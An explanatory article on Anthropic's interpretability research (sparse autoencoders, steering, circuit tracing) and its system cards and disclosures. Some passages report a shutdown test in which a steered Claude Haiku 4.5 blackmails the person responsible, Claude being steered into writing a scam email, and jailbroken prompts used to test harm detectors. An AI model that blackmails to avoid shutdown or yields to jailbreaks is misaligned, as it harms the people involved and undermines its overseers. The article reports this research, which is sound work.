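# Anthropic's interpretability research and what the company discloses about its products

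## What does Anthropic publish about Claude, and where?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops and sells a family of large language models named Claude. A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People use Claude through a chat application, and businesses build it into their own software. Anthropic also employs a team that studies what happens inside Claude while it produces an answer. This research is called interpretability, and the team publishes its findings at length.

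The findings can be very specific. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before Claude wrote any of the second line, internal patterns corresponding to "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those patterns and inserted the one for "green", Claude wrote a line that led up to "green". When they repeated this kind of insertion on a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended in the inserted word in 70% of cases.

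The paper gives the size of the tool that the researchers built to analyse Claude 3.5 Haiku (30 million components) but not the size of the model. Anthropic has not published the size of any Claude model on sale. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's launch page for its newest models, lists a price, a gain in speed and many accomplishments, but not the models' size.

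### The numbers inside a model

The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, and following a piece of text through the model helps explain what these are. Claude handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. Customers pay $8 per million tokens that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts the length of this list at hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

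The vector then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 96. In a transformer, the type of network to which Claude belongs, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token's position to another, so that the end of a line can draw on the beginning. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately through a large bank of neurons, simple units that each compute a single number. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its result to it, and Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. For one token it comes to

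x_final = x_0 + d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n

where x_0 is the token's starting vector and each d is what one layer has added. A last step converts x_final into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks the next token by these scores, and the whole process starts again with the text one token longer.

Parameters are the stored numbers that determine what each of these steps computes. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. During training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm sets the parameters by repeatedly adjusting them to make the right token more probable. After training, they stay the same for every user and every question. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text, including the contents of the residual stream, so they change with every text.

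Anthropic therefore holds every number in Claude and could print them all out, but it would learn very little about Claude's behaviour by doing so. Researchers can read the numbers directly in the simplest case, a transformer with no layers, which Elhage and colleagues considered. This model turns a token into a vector and the vector straight into scores, so multiplying its two tables of parameters together gives, roughly, a list of which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". This direct reading no longer works once a model has layers. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. Halfway up a 50-layer model, 25 layers have written into the stream from a hundred times as many neurons as it has entries, so many signals must share the same entries. Looking at single neurons instead does not obviously help because, as Lindsey and colleagues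 note, one neuron typically performs several seemingly unrelated jobs.

That last difficulty may be smaller than most researchers have thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that flaws in early networks and weak research tools made neurons look more incoherent than they are, and that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. If this is right, the research is easier but still necessary, because understanding a network still requires watching data flow through it and running experiments on it. In *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported that the people who build AI admit they cannot fully control it because they do not fully understand it.

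### Access from inside and from outside

What people can learn about a model depends on what they can inspect. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes black-box methods as reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, and white-box methods as inspecting its activations directly. Someone with black-box access to the couplet sees only its two lines and may suspect that Claude chose "rabbit" early, but the text would look the same if Claude had improvised the rhyme. Someone with white-box access can find the activation pattern for "rabbit" at the line break, remove it and see whether the second line changes.

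Customers have black-box access to Claude. Anthropic does not release the parameters, so nobody can do white-box research on Claude without the company's cooperation. Some other developers release theirs, and anyone with suitable hardware can download these "open-weight" models and examine their internals.

### What the researchers publish

Anthropic's interpretability research grew out of earlier work at OpenAI. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, led work there on what became the Circuits thread, a series of articles published in the online journal *Distill* from 2020 onwards. Olah and the other contributors tried to explain image-recognition networks neuron by neuron. After a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, Olah's new team applied the approach to language models. In a paper that December, Elhage and colleagues compared the task to recovering readable source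 code from a compiled program. They began with transformers of at most two layers and no MLPs, and said they were a very long way from doing the same for a full-sized model. The paper's vocabulary still caught on. The Bau Lab, an academic group that assigns the paper to students, credits it with introducing the idea of the residual stream.

Just over three years later, the team was publishing studies of a production model, one that customers can use. Anthropic says on its website that the team aims to explain how language models behave and to use those explanations to find problems that are hard to see from outside, such as a model whose stated reasoning differs from what it is actually doing. Lindsey recalls that the team originally had a more ambitious goal, to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, and says that over the past year it has moved towards work that can be applied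 to safety sooner.

The team publishes its full papers on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, which began with the 2021 paper. Named researchers write them for other researchers and publish them when a project is ready, with a statement of who did what and an address for correspondence. The papers are very long, and they are web pages with interactive diagrams rather than PDFs, a choice that delighted the software developer Simon Willison (Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*). Anthropic runs the site, so a paper can appear there without a journal's peer review, and readers depend heavily on the researchers to report their own failures. In the 2025 study, Lindsey and colleagues reported that they found signs of planning in only about half of the poems they examined and got satisfying insight from about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. They also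 called their published examples a biased sample of successes.

Some of the team's members do publish in journals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, includes three of them among its many co-authors. However, that paper surveys the field's unsolved problems, so a referee's approval of it would not confirm any finding about Claude.

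Between papers the team posts short notes. In the August 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, the team called them monthly updates and asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's few minutes of remarks at a lab meeting, not like a mature paper. More recent issues open with the same request, and their contents are consistent with it. In the May 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*, three researchers studied how a model names the colour of grass. They found two internal patterns that both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other did not, apparently because it concerns the numerical codes that programmers use for colours. The researchers then tested a way to tell such similar patterns apart on ten small groups of patterns, and it helped a little. A colleague on the team edits each note, but the notes do not go through outside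 review. A note in the June 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates* reports experiments on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so other researchers could repeat them without Anthropic's help.

Anthropic summarizes the main results for general readers in posts on its website, which lists 35 under interpretability. These posts are much easier to read but less precise (for example, "AI models like Claude talk in words but think in numbers"). Anthropic has also released some code. In May 2025, it published a library that draws attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model's internal patterns influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. The library runs on open-weight models, but people outside the company can't use it on Claude because they don't have Claude's parameters.

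### What the company publishes about its products

The main product document is the system card, a report on tests and risks that Anthropic publishes when it releases a model. Its readers include customers, policymakers and safety researchers. Anthropic published the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Fable and Mythos are two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity and is for vetted users. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. The card also covers the model's skill at attacking software and its responses to harmful requests.

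Outsiders play a limited part in this. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how far the model could automate AI research, and Anthropic described the results as consistent with its own assessment. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the card for the 5.2 models also has a METR section. Zvi Mowshowitz writes long public critiques of these cards, and this one appeared two days after the launch. Such critiques can be probing, but they appear after the product is on sale and rely on what Anthropic chose to publish.

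Risk reports give Anthropic's reasoning about how dangerous its models are at a given time, and they need not coincide with a launch. The September 2026 card cites an August risk report to explain why Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company had become less certain after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

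The Transparency Hub, a section of Anthropic's website, mostly summarizes other material. Anthropic describes the Hub's model reports as accessible highlights of longer technical assessments, with a summary for each model. On another page, Anthropic covers its voluntary commitments and invites comments from policymakers and the AI community. The Hub also has some original material, such as the half-yearly figures Anthropic publishes on government requests for user data.

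Anthropic also publishes the system prompts for its chat applications, which are the standing instructions Claude receives before a user's first message, and revises them as models change. Unlike most of the product documents, these prompts are part of the product itself. They do not include the instructions that other businesses write when they build on Claude.

Companies make legal filings because a statute, court or regulator requires them. Lawyers are heavily involved in writing them, and a false statement can bring penalties, so outsiders have a reason to trust them that doesn't apply to a blog post. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework, for example, to comply with a California law on the most advanced models. It has also voluntarily answered a questionnaire that resembles a legal filing, under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which grew out of talks among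 the G7 countries. When asked about data quality and bias in training, Anthropic referred readers to the Transparency Hub, and when asked about copyright, it referred them to the Hub and a system card. The Hub condenses the system cards, so anyone who follows these references to learn about Claude's training data ends up at a short passage in a card.

### Two meanings of transparency

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* reproduces that passage for the Claude 4 models. Anthropic describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who agreed to share them, and text the company generated itself. The Stanford researchers, who score AI developers on 100 points of disclosure, gave Anthropic credit for naming these kinds of data but none for disclosing the amount, which the company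 declined to state to protect its competitive position.

"Transparency" here means accounting for how a company made and tested a product. The word can also mean explaining how a model computes, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the couplet. The two senses are easy to confuse, so a company known for openness in one may get undeserved credit in the other. OpenAI published the number of GPT-3's layers and parameters, but those figures don't explain why GPT-3 wrote what it wrote. Similarly, a diagram of how Claude arrives at "rabbit" doesn't help a publisher find out whether Claude learned from its books.

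Anthropic's interpretability research and its product disclosures overlap in testing. Researchers who can see inside a model may catch things that don't show in its answers, and Anthropic has begun to include such results in its system cards. For the card of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the interpretability team compared the model's activations on contrasting prompts to identify the internal patterns that mattered for safety.

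## How did Anthropic find readable concepts inside its models?

Anthropic's researchers call these internal patterns features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Features are unlabelled, so researchers have to find them, and examining single neurons is often confusing because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers can't tell which of these the model is reading just from seeing that the neuron is active. They call a neuron with several meanings polysemantic.

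### More concepts than dimensions

Anthropic's work was guided by an explanation called the superposition hypothesis, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions (entries in its list of activations) by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles to each other, but thousands of dimensions have room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles. Because the directions overlap, when one concept is active, others look slightly active too, which is called interference. Most concepts are absent from most texts, so they rarely interfere with each other.

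Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training really produces this arrangement. Their toy model takes a list of feature values x, compresses it into a shorter list h, and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The smallest interesting case stores two features in one number. With W = [1, −1] and b = 0, h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, with x = (0.8, 0), then h is 0.8. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives (0.8, −0.8), and ReLU turns that into (0.8, 0), which matches the input. If only the second is active, with x = (0, 0.5), then h is −0.5 and the model recovers (0, 0.5). The scheme fails only when both are active. For example, (0.8, 0.5) gives h = 0.3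 and comes back as (0.3, 0).

The benefit of this depends on how often the features are active. Suppose each is active with probability p, independently of the other, and takes any value between 0 and 1 when it is. A model that stores only the first feature has an average squared error of p/3, while one that stores both has an error of p²/3. If each feature is active 5% of the time, storing both makes the error twenty times smaller. If both are always active, the two errors are equal.

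Trained models behaved the same way. Given two dimensions and five features of unequal importance that were always active, the model stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the five features were equally important and each active 5% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. ReLU helps by removing small amounts of interference. Without it, a model never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. The researchers knew of no earlier clear demonstration of superposition in a neural network. But they had built the data to have rare, separate features, and they said it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

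### The sparse autoencoder

If the hypothesis is right, the activations for a token are a sum of a few directions from a very long list, which the researchers have to discover. They first tried training models without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They then turned to dictionary learning, a family of methods that infer such a list from many examples. They chose a simple version called a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set, partly because a more powerful method might recover information that the model itself cannot access.

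Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, define the autoencoder in three steps. Let x be the activations for one token, a list of D numbers that the researchers have rescaled so that its squared length averages D. Let F be the number of features in the dictionary, which is much larger than D. The encoder works out how active each feature is:

f_i(x) = ReLU(u_i · x + a_i)

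Here u_i is a list of D weights for feature i, u_i · x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and a_i is a constant. The result, f_i(x), is zero unless the sum is positive. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

x̂ = c + f_1(x)v_1 + f_2(x)v_2 + … + f_F(x)v_F

Each v_i is a list of D numbers that gives the direction of feature i, c is a constant list, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts u, a, v and c to make the following loss as small as possible:

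L = average over x of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ( f_1(x)‖v_1‖ + … + f_F(x)‖v_F‖ ) ]

The double bars mean the length of the arrow in space that a list of numbers describes. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using features. λ, which is 5 in this study, sets how much the penalty counts.

Training needs both parts. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more features than dimensions could rebuild every x perfectly from meaningless directions, and with the penalty alone it would switch every feature off. Together, the two parts favour directions of which only a few are needed to rebuild a typical token's x. Each f_i(x) is multiplied by the length of v_i because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making its activations tiny and its directions very long.

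The penalty also makes the autoencoder set feature values too low. Suppose a single feature, with a direction of length 1, should have the value 0.8. If the autoencoder gives it the value f, the loss is (0.8 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 0.8 − λ/2. Templeton and colleagues call this effect shrinkage and believe that it does significant harm.

The autoencoder learns features without being given a list of concepts. Researchers then name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, or by having a language model read them.

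### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues tried the method on a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and closely studied one with 4,096 features. Of those features, 168 were never active in 100 million examples, and another 292 were active less than once in a million.

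One of the others responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated this feature, and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The researchers could not have found it by looking at neurons, because the top 20 examples for each neuron included only one Arabic example in total. A second model, trained on the same data from a different random start, had a very similar feature (correlation 0.91). When the researchers held the feature at its maximum while the model was continuing the sequence 1, 2, 3, the model produced Arabic script.

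The researchers had picked this feature because it was easy to test. To judge typical features, one researcher scored a mix of features and neurons on how well each fitted an explanation, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a guess. The researchers also ran the method on a copy of the model with its weights shuffled. Most of the interpretable features in that copy responded to a single token, so the richer features seem to depend on what the model had learned, not just on patterns in the text.

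A one-layer model is weak, so it was unclear whether the method would work on a model people use. Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model on sale at the time. They took activations from the residual stream halfway through the model and trained three dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

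| Features in the dictionary | Share dead | Live features | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

As the last column shows, a broad feature in a small dictionary can split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. So the concepts the autoencoder finds in Claude depend partly on how many features the researchers allow.

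Some of the live features were abstract. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on text about the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Another was active on bugs in computer code, including misspelled variable names in three programming languages and attempts to divide by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence.

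The researchers tested whether these features affect what Claude does by steering, which means adding or removing a direction in the model's activations. When they set the code-error feature to three times its highest observed value, Claude reported an error in code that had none. When they set it to a strongly negative value, Claude ignored a real bug and gave the output that the correct code would have produced. Steering with a feature for addition made Claude say that code multiplying 1 by 2 would print 3.

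Some of these tests concerned safety. Claude 3 Sonnet normally refused to write an email asking a stranger for money, but it wrote one when the researchers amplified a feature for scam emails. When a user told it to forget a word, it claimed that it had, although a model of this kind cannot do so. After the researchers amplified a feature for inner conflict, it repeated the word and said that it could not forget. Templeton and colleagues warned against concluding much from the existence of features for deception, because a model can have a concept of lying without telling lies.

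The dictionaries were also far from complete. Claude could name every London borough when asked, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Common concepts usually had a feature of their own and rare ones usually didn't. The researchers estimated that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live features. They thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding everything, and that doing so would take much more computing than training Claude had.

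### Golden Gate Claude

For 24 hours in May 2024, the same week the paper came out, Anthropic let the public talk to a steered model. Users of its chat website could click on a small bridge icon to get a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, if asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and if asked for a love story, it would write about a car longing to cross the bridge. Willison, in *Golden Gate Claude*, called the model "absurdly fun and weird". When he asked it to name a pet pelican, it first suggested "Golden Gate".

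Anthropic stressed that it had changed the model's activations directly, rather than instructing the model to talk about bridges or training it on texts about them, either of which could produce similar answers. The demonstration gave people with only black-box access a rare chance to see the effect of a white-box experiment, and it was convincing evidence that this direction is related to the bridge. It is weaker evidence about how Claude normally works, because in the paper's version of the test, the researchers set the feature to ten times the highest value they had observed. The Golden Gate Bridge is also an unusually clear concept, so the result does not show that most features would steer as neatly.

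### Does the dictionary capture what the model uses?

One way to check a dictionary is to put its reconstruction into the model in place of the real activations and see how much worse the model predicts text. Bricken and colleagues did this with their one-layer model. A dictionary of 4,096 features avoided 79% of the loss in prediction that deleting the neurons' output would have caused, and one of 131,072 features avoided 94.5%. This suggests that a bigger dictionary helps considerably, though the researchers advised taking the percentages with "a significant grain of salt". They expected a long tail of rare features, so that each further gain would need more features than the last. This is a serious limit for a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, where finding the full set may take too much computation.

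There is also no list of the true concepts in Claude to compare a dictionary with, and an autoencoder can achieve a low loss without finding them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model really uses, the autoencoders should help detect users with harmful intentions, even when those users disguise their requests in new ways.

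The team worked with Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google. They collected about 4,000 training prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and disguised some of the harmful ones with jailbreaks, texts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They also made some harmless prompts look harmful, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous request contained. Then they tested detectors on other prompts, with jailbreaks and disguises they had held back from training.

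The standard method for this task is a linear probe, which learns a weight for each entry of the activations from labelled examples, then uses the weighted sum to classify the prompt. The probe was almost perfect, even on the new disguises. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. One that combined about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

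*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders at tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data, though it did not rule out other uses. Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of their research on sparse autoencoders. They kept them as a tool because the features had helped them notice flaws in their own data, such as formatting differences that a detector could exploit.

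Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the experiment did not really test whether the autoencoders had worked. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better detectors, because a classifier based on a few clear concepts will not necessarily handle new cases better. On this view, the result counts more against interpretability as a tool for such tasks than against autoencoders. Neel Nanda, a DeepMind co-author, answered that such a large gap still implied that the autoencoders had missed the right concepts. He added that he had also changed his mind because of other failures and the lack of convincing successes.

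Marks's reply is persuasive about the detectors that used only a few features, but it doesn't cover another test that Smith and colleagues ran. They trained an ordinary linear probe on the autoencoder's whole reconstruction, with no limit on the number of features, and it too did significantly worse on new prompts. The autoencoder had evidently discarded information that mattered for recognising harm. The test doesn't settle why. The autoencoder may have been poor, or "harmful intent" may be a human category that the model represents as a mixture of many others.

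The two approaches also suit different situations. A linear probe needs labelled examples of the concept it is meant to detect. Templeton and colleagues tried building directions from only the one or few examples they had used to pick out a feature, and those directions mostly failed to steer Claude where the features succeeded. An autoencoder takes a lot of compute to train, but it then provides millions of candidate features, including ones that nobody thought to look for, such as the inner-conflict feature. Marks and his critics largely agreed on this point. One critic compared sparse autoencoders to clustering algorithms, which sort data into useful groups that aren't necessarily the true ones, and Marks said that he had always treated them that way.

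### Are the neurons readable after all?

Cammarata objects to the premise, since researchers may not need a dictionary at all if most neurons already make sense. He begins with an example he helped make famous. In 2019, he and Chris Olah studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, and they presented this as a case of superposition. He now says they misread it, because no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination. He also says he knows of no other published example with the right structure.

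He has also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. At least 99% of the neurons in the new version's last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

For language models, his main evidence is a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. He counts each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, and estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He attributes most of the apparent confusion to neurons' jobs expanding during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily think these jobs were unrelated.

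These figures are very far from the median score of 0 that Bricken and colleagues gave to neurons. Part of the difference could be real, since a one-layer model from 2023 is a poor guide to a modern one, but the scoring methods also differed. Bricken and colleagues sampled weak activations as well as strong ones, because many neurons with several meanings appear to have only one in their strongest examples. Cammarata says his percentages depend on how many of the weak activations are considered and on what counts as one job, and he advises against treating them as precise. A blind comparison on the same modern model, with the same scoring rules, would be much more informative than either number.

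Cammarata has good reason to separate polysemantic neurons from superposition, because neurons can have several meanings without it. Bricken and colleagues gave an example. Imagine a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds to one situation, the model predicts perfectly there and gives three tokens equal probability otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two unrelated situations, the model always gives two tokens equal probability, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though the model isn't storing extra features in overlapping directions.

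However, Cammarata's audit is about neurons, while the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet describe the residual stream. Even if every neuron had one clear job, the neurons' signals would still have to share space in the stream. If his findings hold up, they weaken the case for the 2023 dictionary, which the researchers built from neurons, more than the case for the 2024 ones. They would also let researchers explain what is in the stream by identifying the neurons that put it there.

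### Choosing among millions of features

Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders to study worrying behaviour in its models, and two of its 2026 notes deal with the practical difficulty of having so many features. An autoencoder describes each token separately, so even a short conversation can produce thousands or millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. In June, Anthropic described a simple remedy by participants in its fellowship programme, who averaged the residual stream over each speaker's turn and trained an autoencoder on the averages. In one test, a model had wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary autoencoder's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the one trained on averages concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

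Averaging makes it harder to identify a specific turn from its features. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick the right turn out of ten using only the turn's features, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% of the time with the ordinary ones, which often pointed to exact words. But when it had to choose which features better described a turn overall, it preferred the averaged ones 77% of the time.

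The other problem is that a feature's label may not reveal what the feature does. For example, only one of the two "green" features in the May note affected the answer about grass. To test how well a label predicts the effect of steering, Anthropic assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group would change Claude's answer to a given question. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the candidates, on a scale where always placing the right one first would score 0 and random guessing would average 0.5. Given the texts that most strongly activated each feature, the usual basis for naming it, the model scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the later features that each candidate influences improved the score to 0.381, and adding the output tokens that each one promotes improved it to 0.355.

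The researchers chose these groups to be hard, so most labels may still be useful, but the scores mean that a plausible label is not enough when the stakes are high. In one safety test, a model learns that it is about to be shut down and has the chance to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally does not. Turning up one feature related to desperation made it blackmail the person, while turning up another with a very similar label did not.

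Following the connections between features is hard because superposition affects connections too. The model's weights can link two features only because they overlap. The method in the May note partly avoids this problem by emphasizing links between features that are often active together. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these accidental links a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general. The team used attribution graphs to study one prompt at a time mainly to avoid such links.

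## How do researchers trace the steps by which Claude reaches an answer?

Knowing which features are active does not explain an answer, because it leaves out how the features affect one another. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe a way to trace those effects on a single prompt. They tried it on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues used it to study many of Claude's behaviours, including the couplet about the rabbit.

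Sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to tracing these steps because they describe the activations at one point in the model, while a trace has to follow the computation from one point to the next. Much of that computation happens in the MLPs, where the effect of one feature on another depends on what else is active. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) addresses this problem with transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP's output from its input using a small number of active features. Researchers can then study those features in place of the MLP's neurons.

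### A readable stand-in for the model

Ameisen and colleagues use a variant, the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For a feature i that reads the residual stream x_k at layer k, the activity is

a_i = JumpReLU(u_i · x_k)

As in the sparse autoencoder, u_i is the feature's list of weights. JumpReLU keeps a number that is above a threshold and turns any other number into zero. To reconstruct the MLP output at layer m, the transcoder adds up what all the features from layer m and earlier layers write there:

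ŷ_m = Σ a_i v_{i,m}

Here v_{i,m} is the list of numbers that feature i writes to layer m. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, where y_m is the MLP's true output:

L = Σ_m ‖y_m − ŷ_m‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c ‖V_i‖ a_i)

The two parts serve the same purposes as in the autoencoder's loss. V_i consists of feature i's lists for all the layers it writes to, joined end to end, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one.

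The researchers let features write to many layers because models often strengthen the same signal in one layer after another. Ordinary transcoders, with a separate set of features for each layer, show this as a long chain of near-identical features. In one comparison, the average path from prompt to output had 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder's reconstructions produces what the researchers call a replacement model. The largest version for the 18-layer research model had 10 million features and picked the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, though it also excluded tokens that the original got wrong. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active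 on each token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model.

Because the stand-in's output differs from the original's so often, the researchers build a closer copy for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token's position draws on each earlier one. They also record the factors by which the model rescales its activations, and the gap between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction. In the copy, they freeze the attention patterns and scaling factors and add the gaps back in as error terms. These changes guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the copy reaches the output in the same way.

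### Drawing the graph

Freezing these parts makes the direct effect of one feature on another proportional to how active the first one is. Ameisen and colleagues can therefore give each connection, or edge, a definite weight. For a source feature s and a target feature t, it is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

w(s→t) = Σ_m v_{s,m}ᵀ J_m u_t

The sum runs over the layers from the source's layer to the one just before the target's. The list v_{s,m} is what the source writes at layer m, and u_t is what the target responds to. J_m is a table of numbers describing how information gets from the source's token and layer to the target's, either by staying in the residual stream or by moving between tokens through the frozen attention. If both features are on the same token and attention isn't involved, w mostly measures how well the source's output lines up with what the target responds to.

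The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" has a threshold of 1. A "Texas" feature with activity 2 and w = 0.3 contributes 0.6, and a feature for saying a capital city with activity 1.5 and w = 0.4 also contributes 0.6. Neither is enough alone, but together they give 1.2 and the "Austin" feature becomes active. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

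A graph's nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the edges and scale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. If "Dallas" supplies half the input to "Texas" and "Texas" supplies 40% of the input to the output, that path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With all the scaled weights in a table A, the combined strength of the paths between every pair of nodes is

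B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, the table that leaves a list unchanged when multiplied by it. The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and all but about one in 500 edges.

The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes, which is still too many to take in, so researchers label the features and group those that do the same job on the prompt. In a prompt about a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", for example, three features responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, mattered for completing the acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method was good enough, so the simplified diagrams depend partly on their judgement.

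### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with an unfinished sentence, "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Claude could have produced the same answer either by taking these steps or by having memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

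The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated others that promote saying the name of a capital. These and the Texas features then activated features for saying "Austin". Other connections went directly from Dallas to Austin.

The graph describes the copy, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening in Claude itself. They had fixed the labels and groups beforehand. They suppressed the Dallas features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values. This weakened the Texas features but barely changed the features for saying a capital, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

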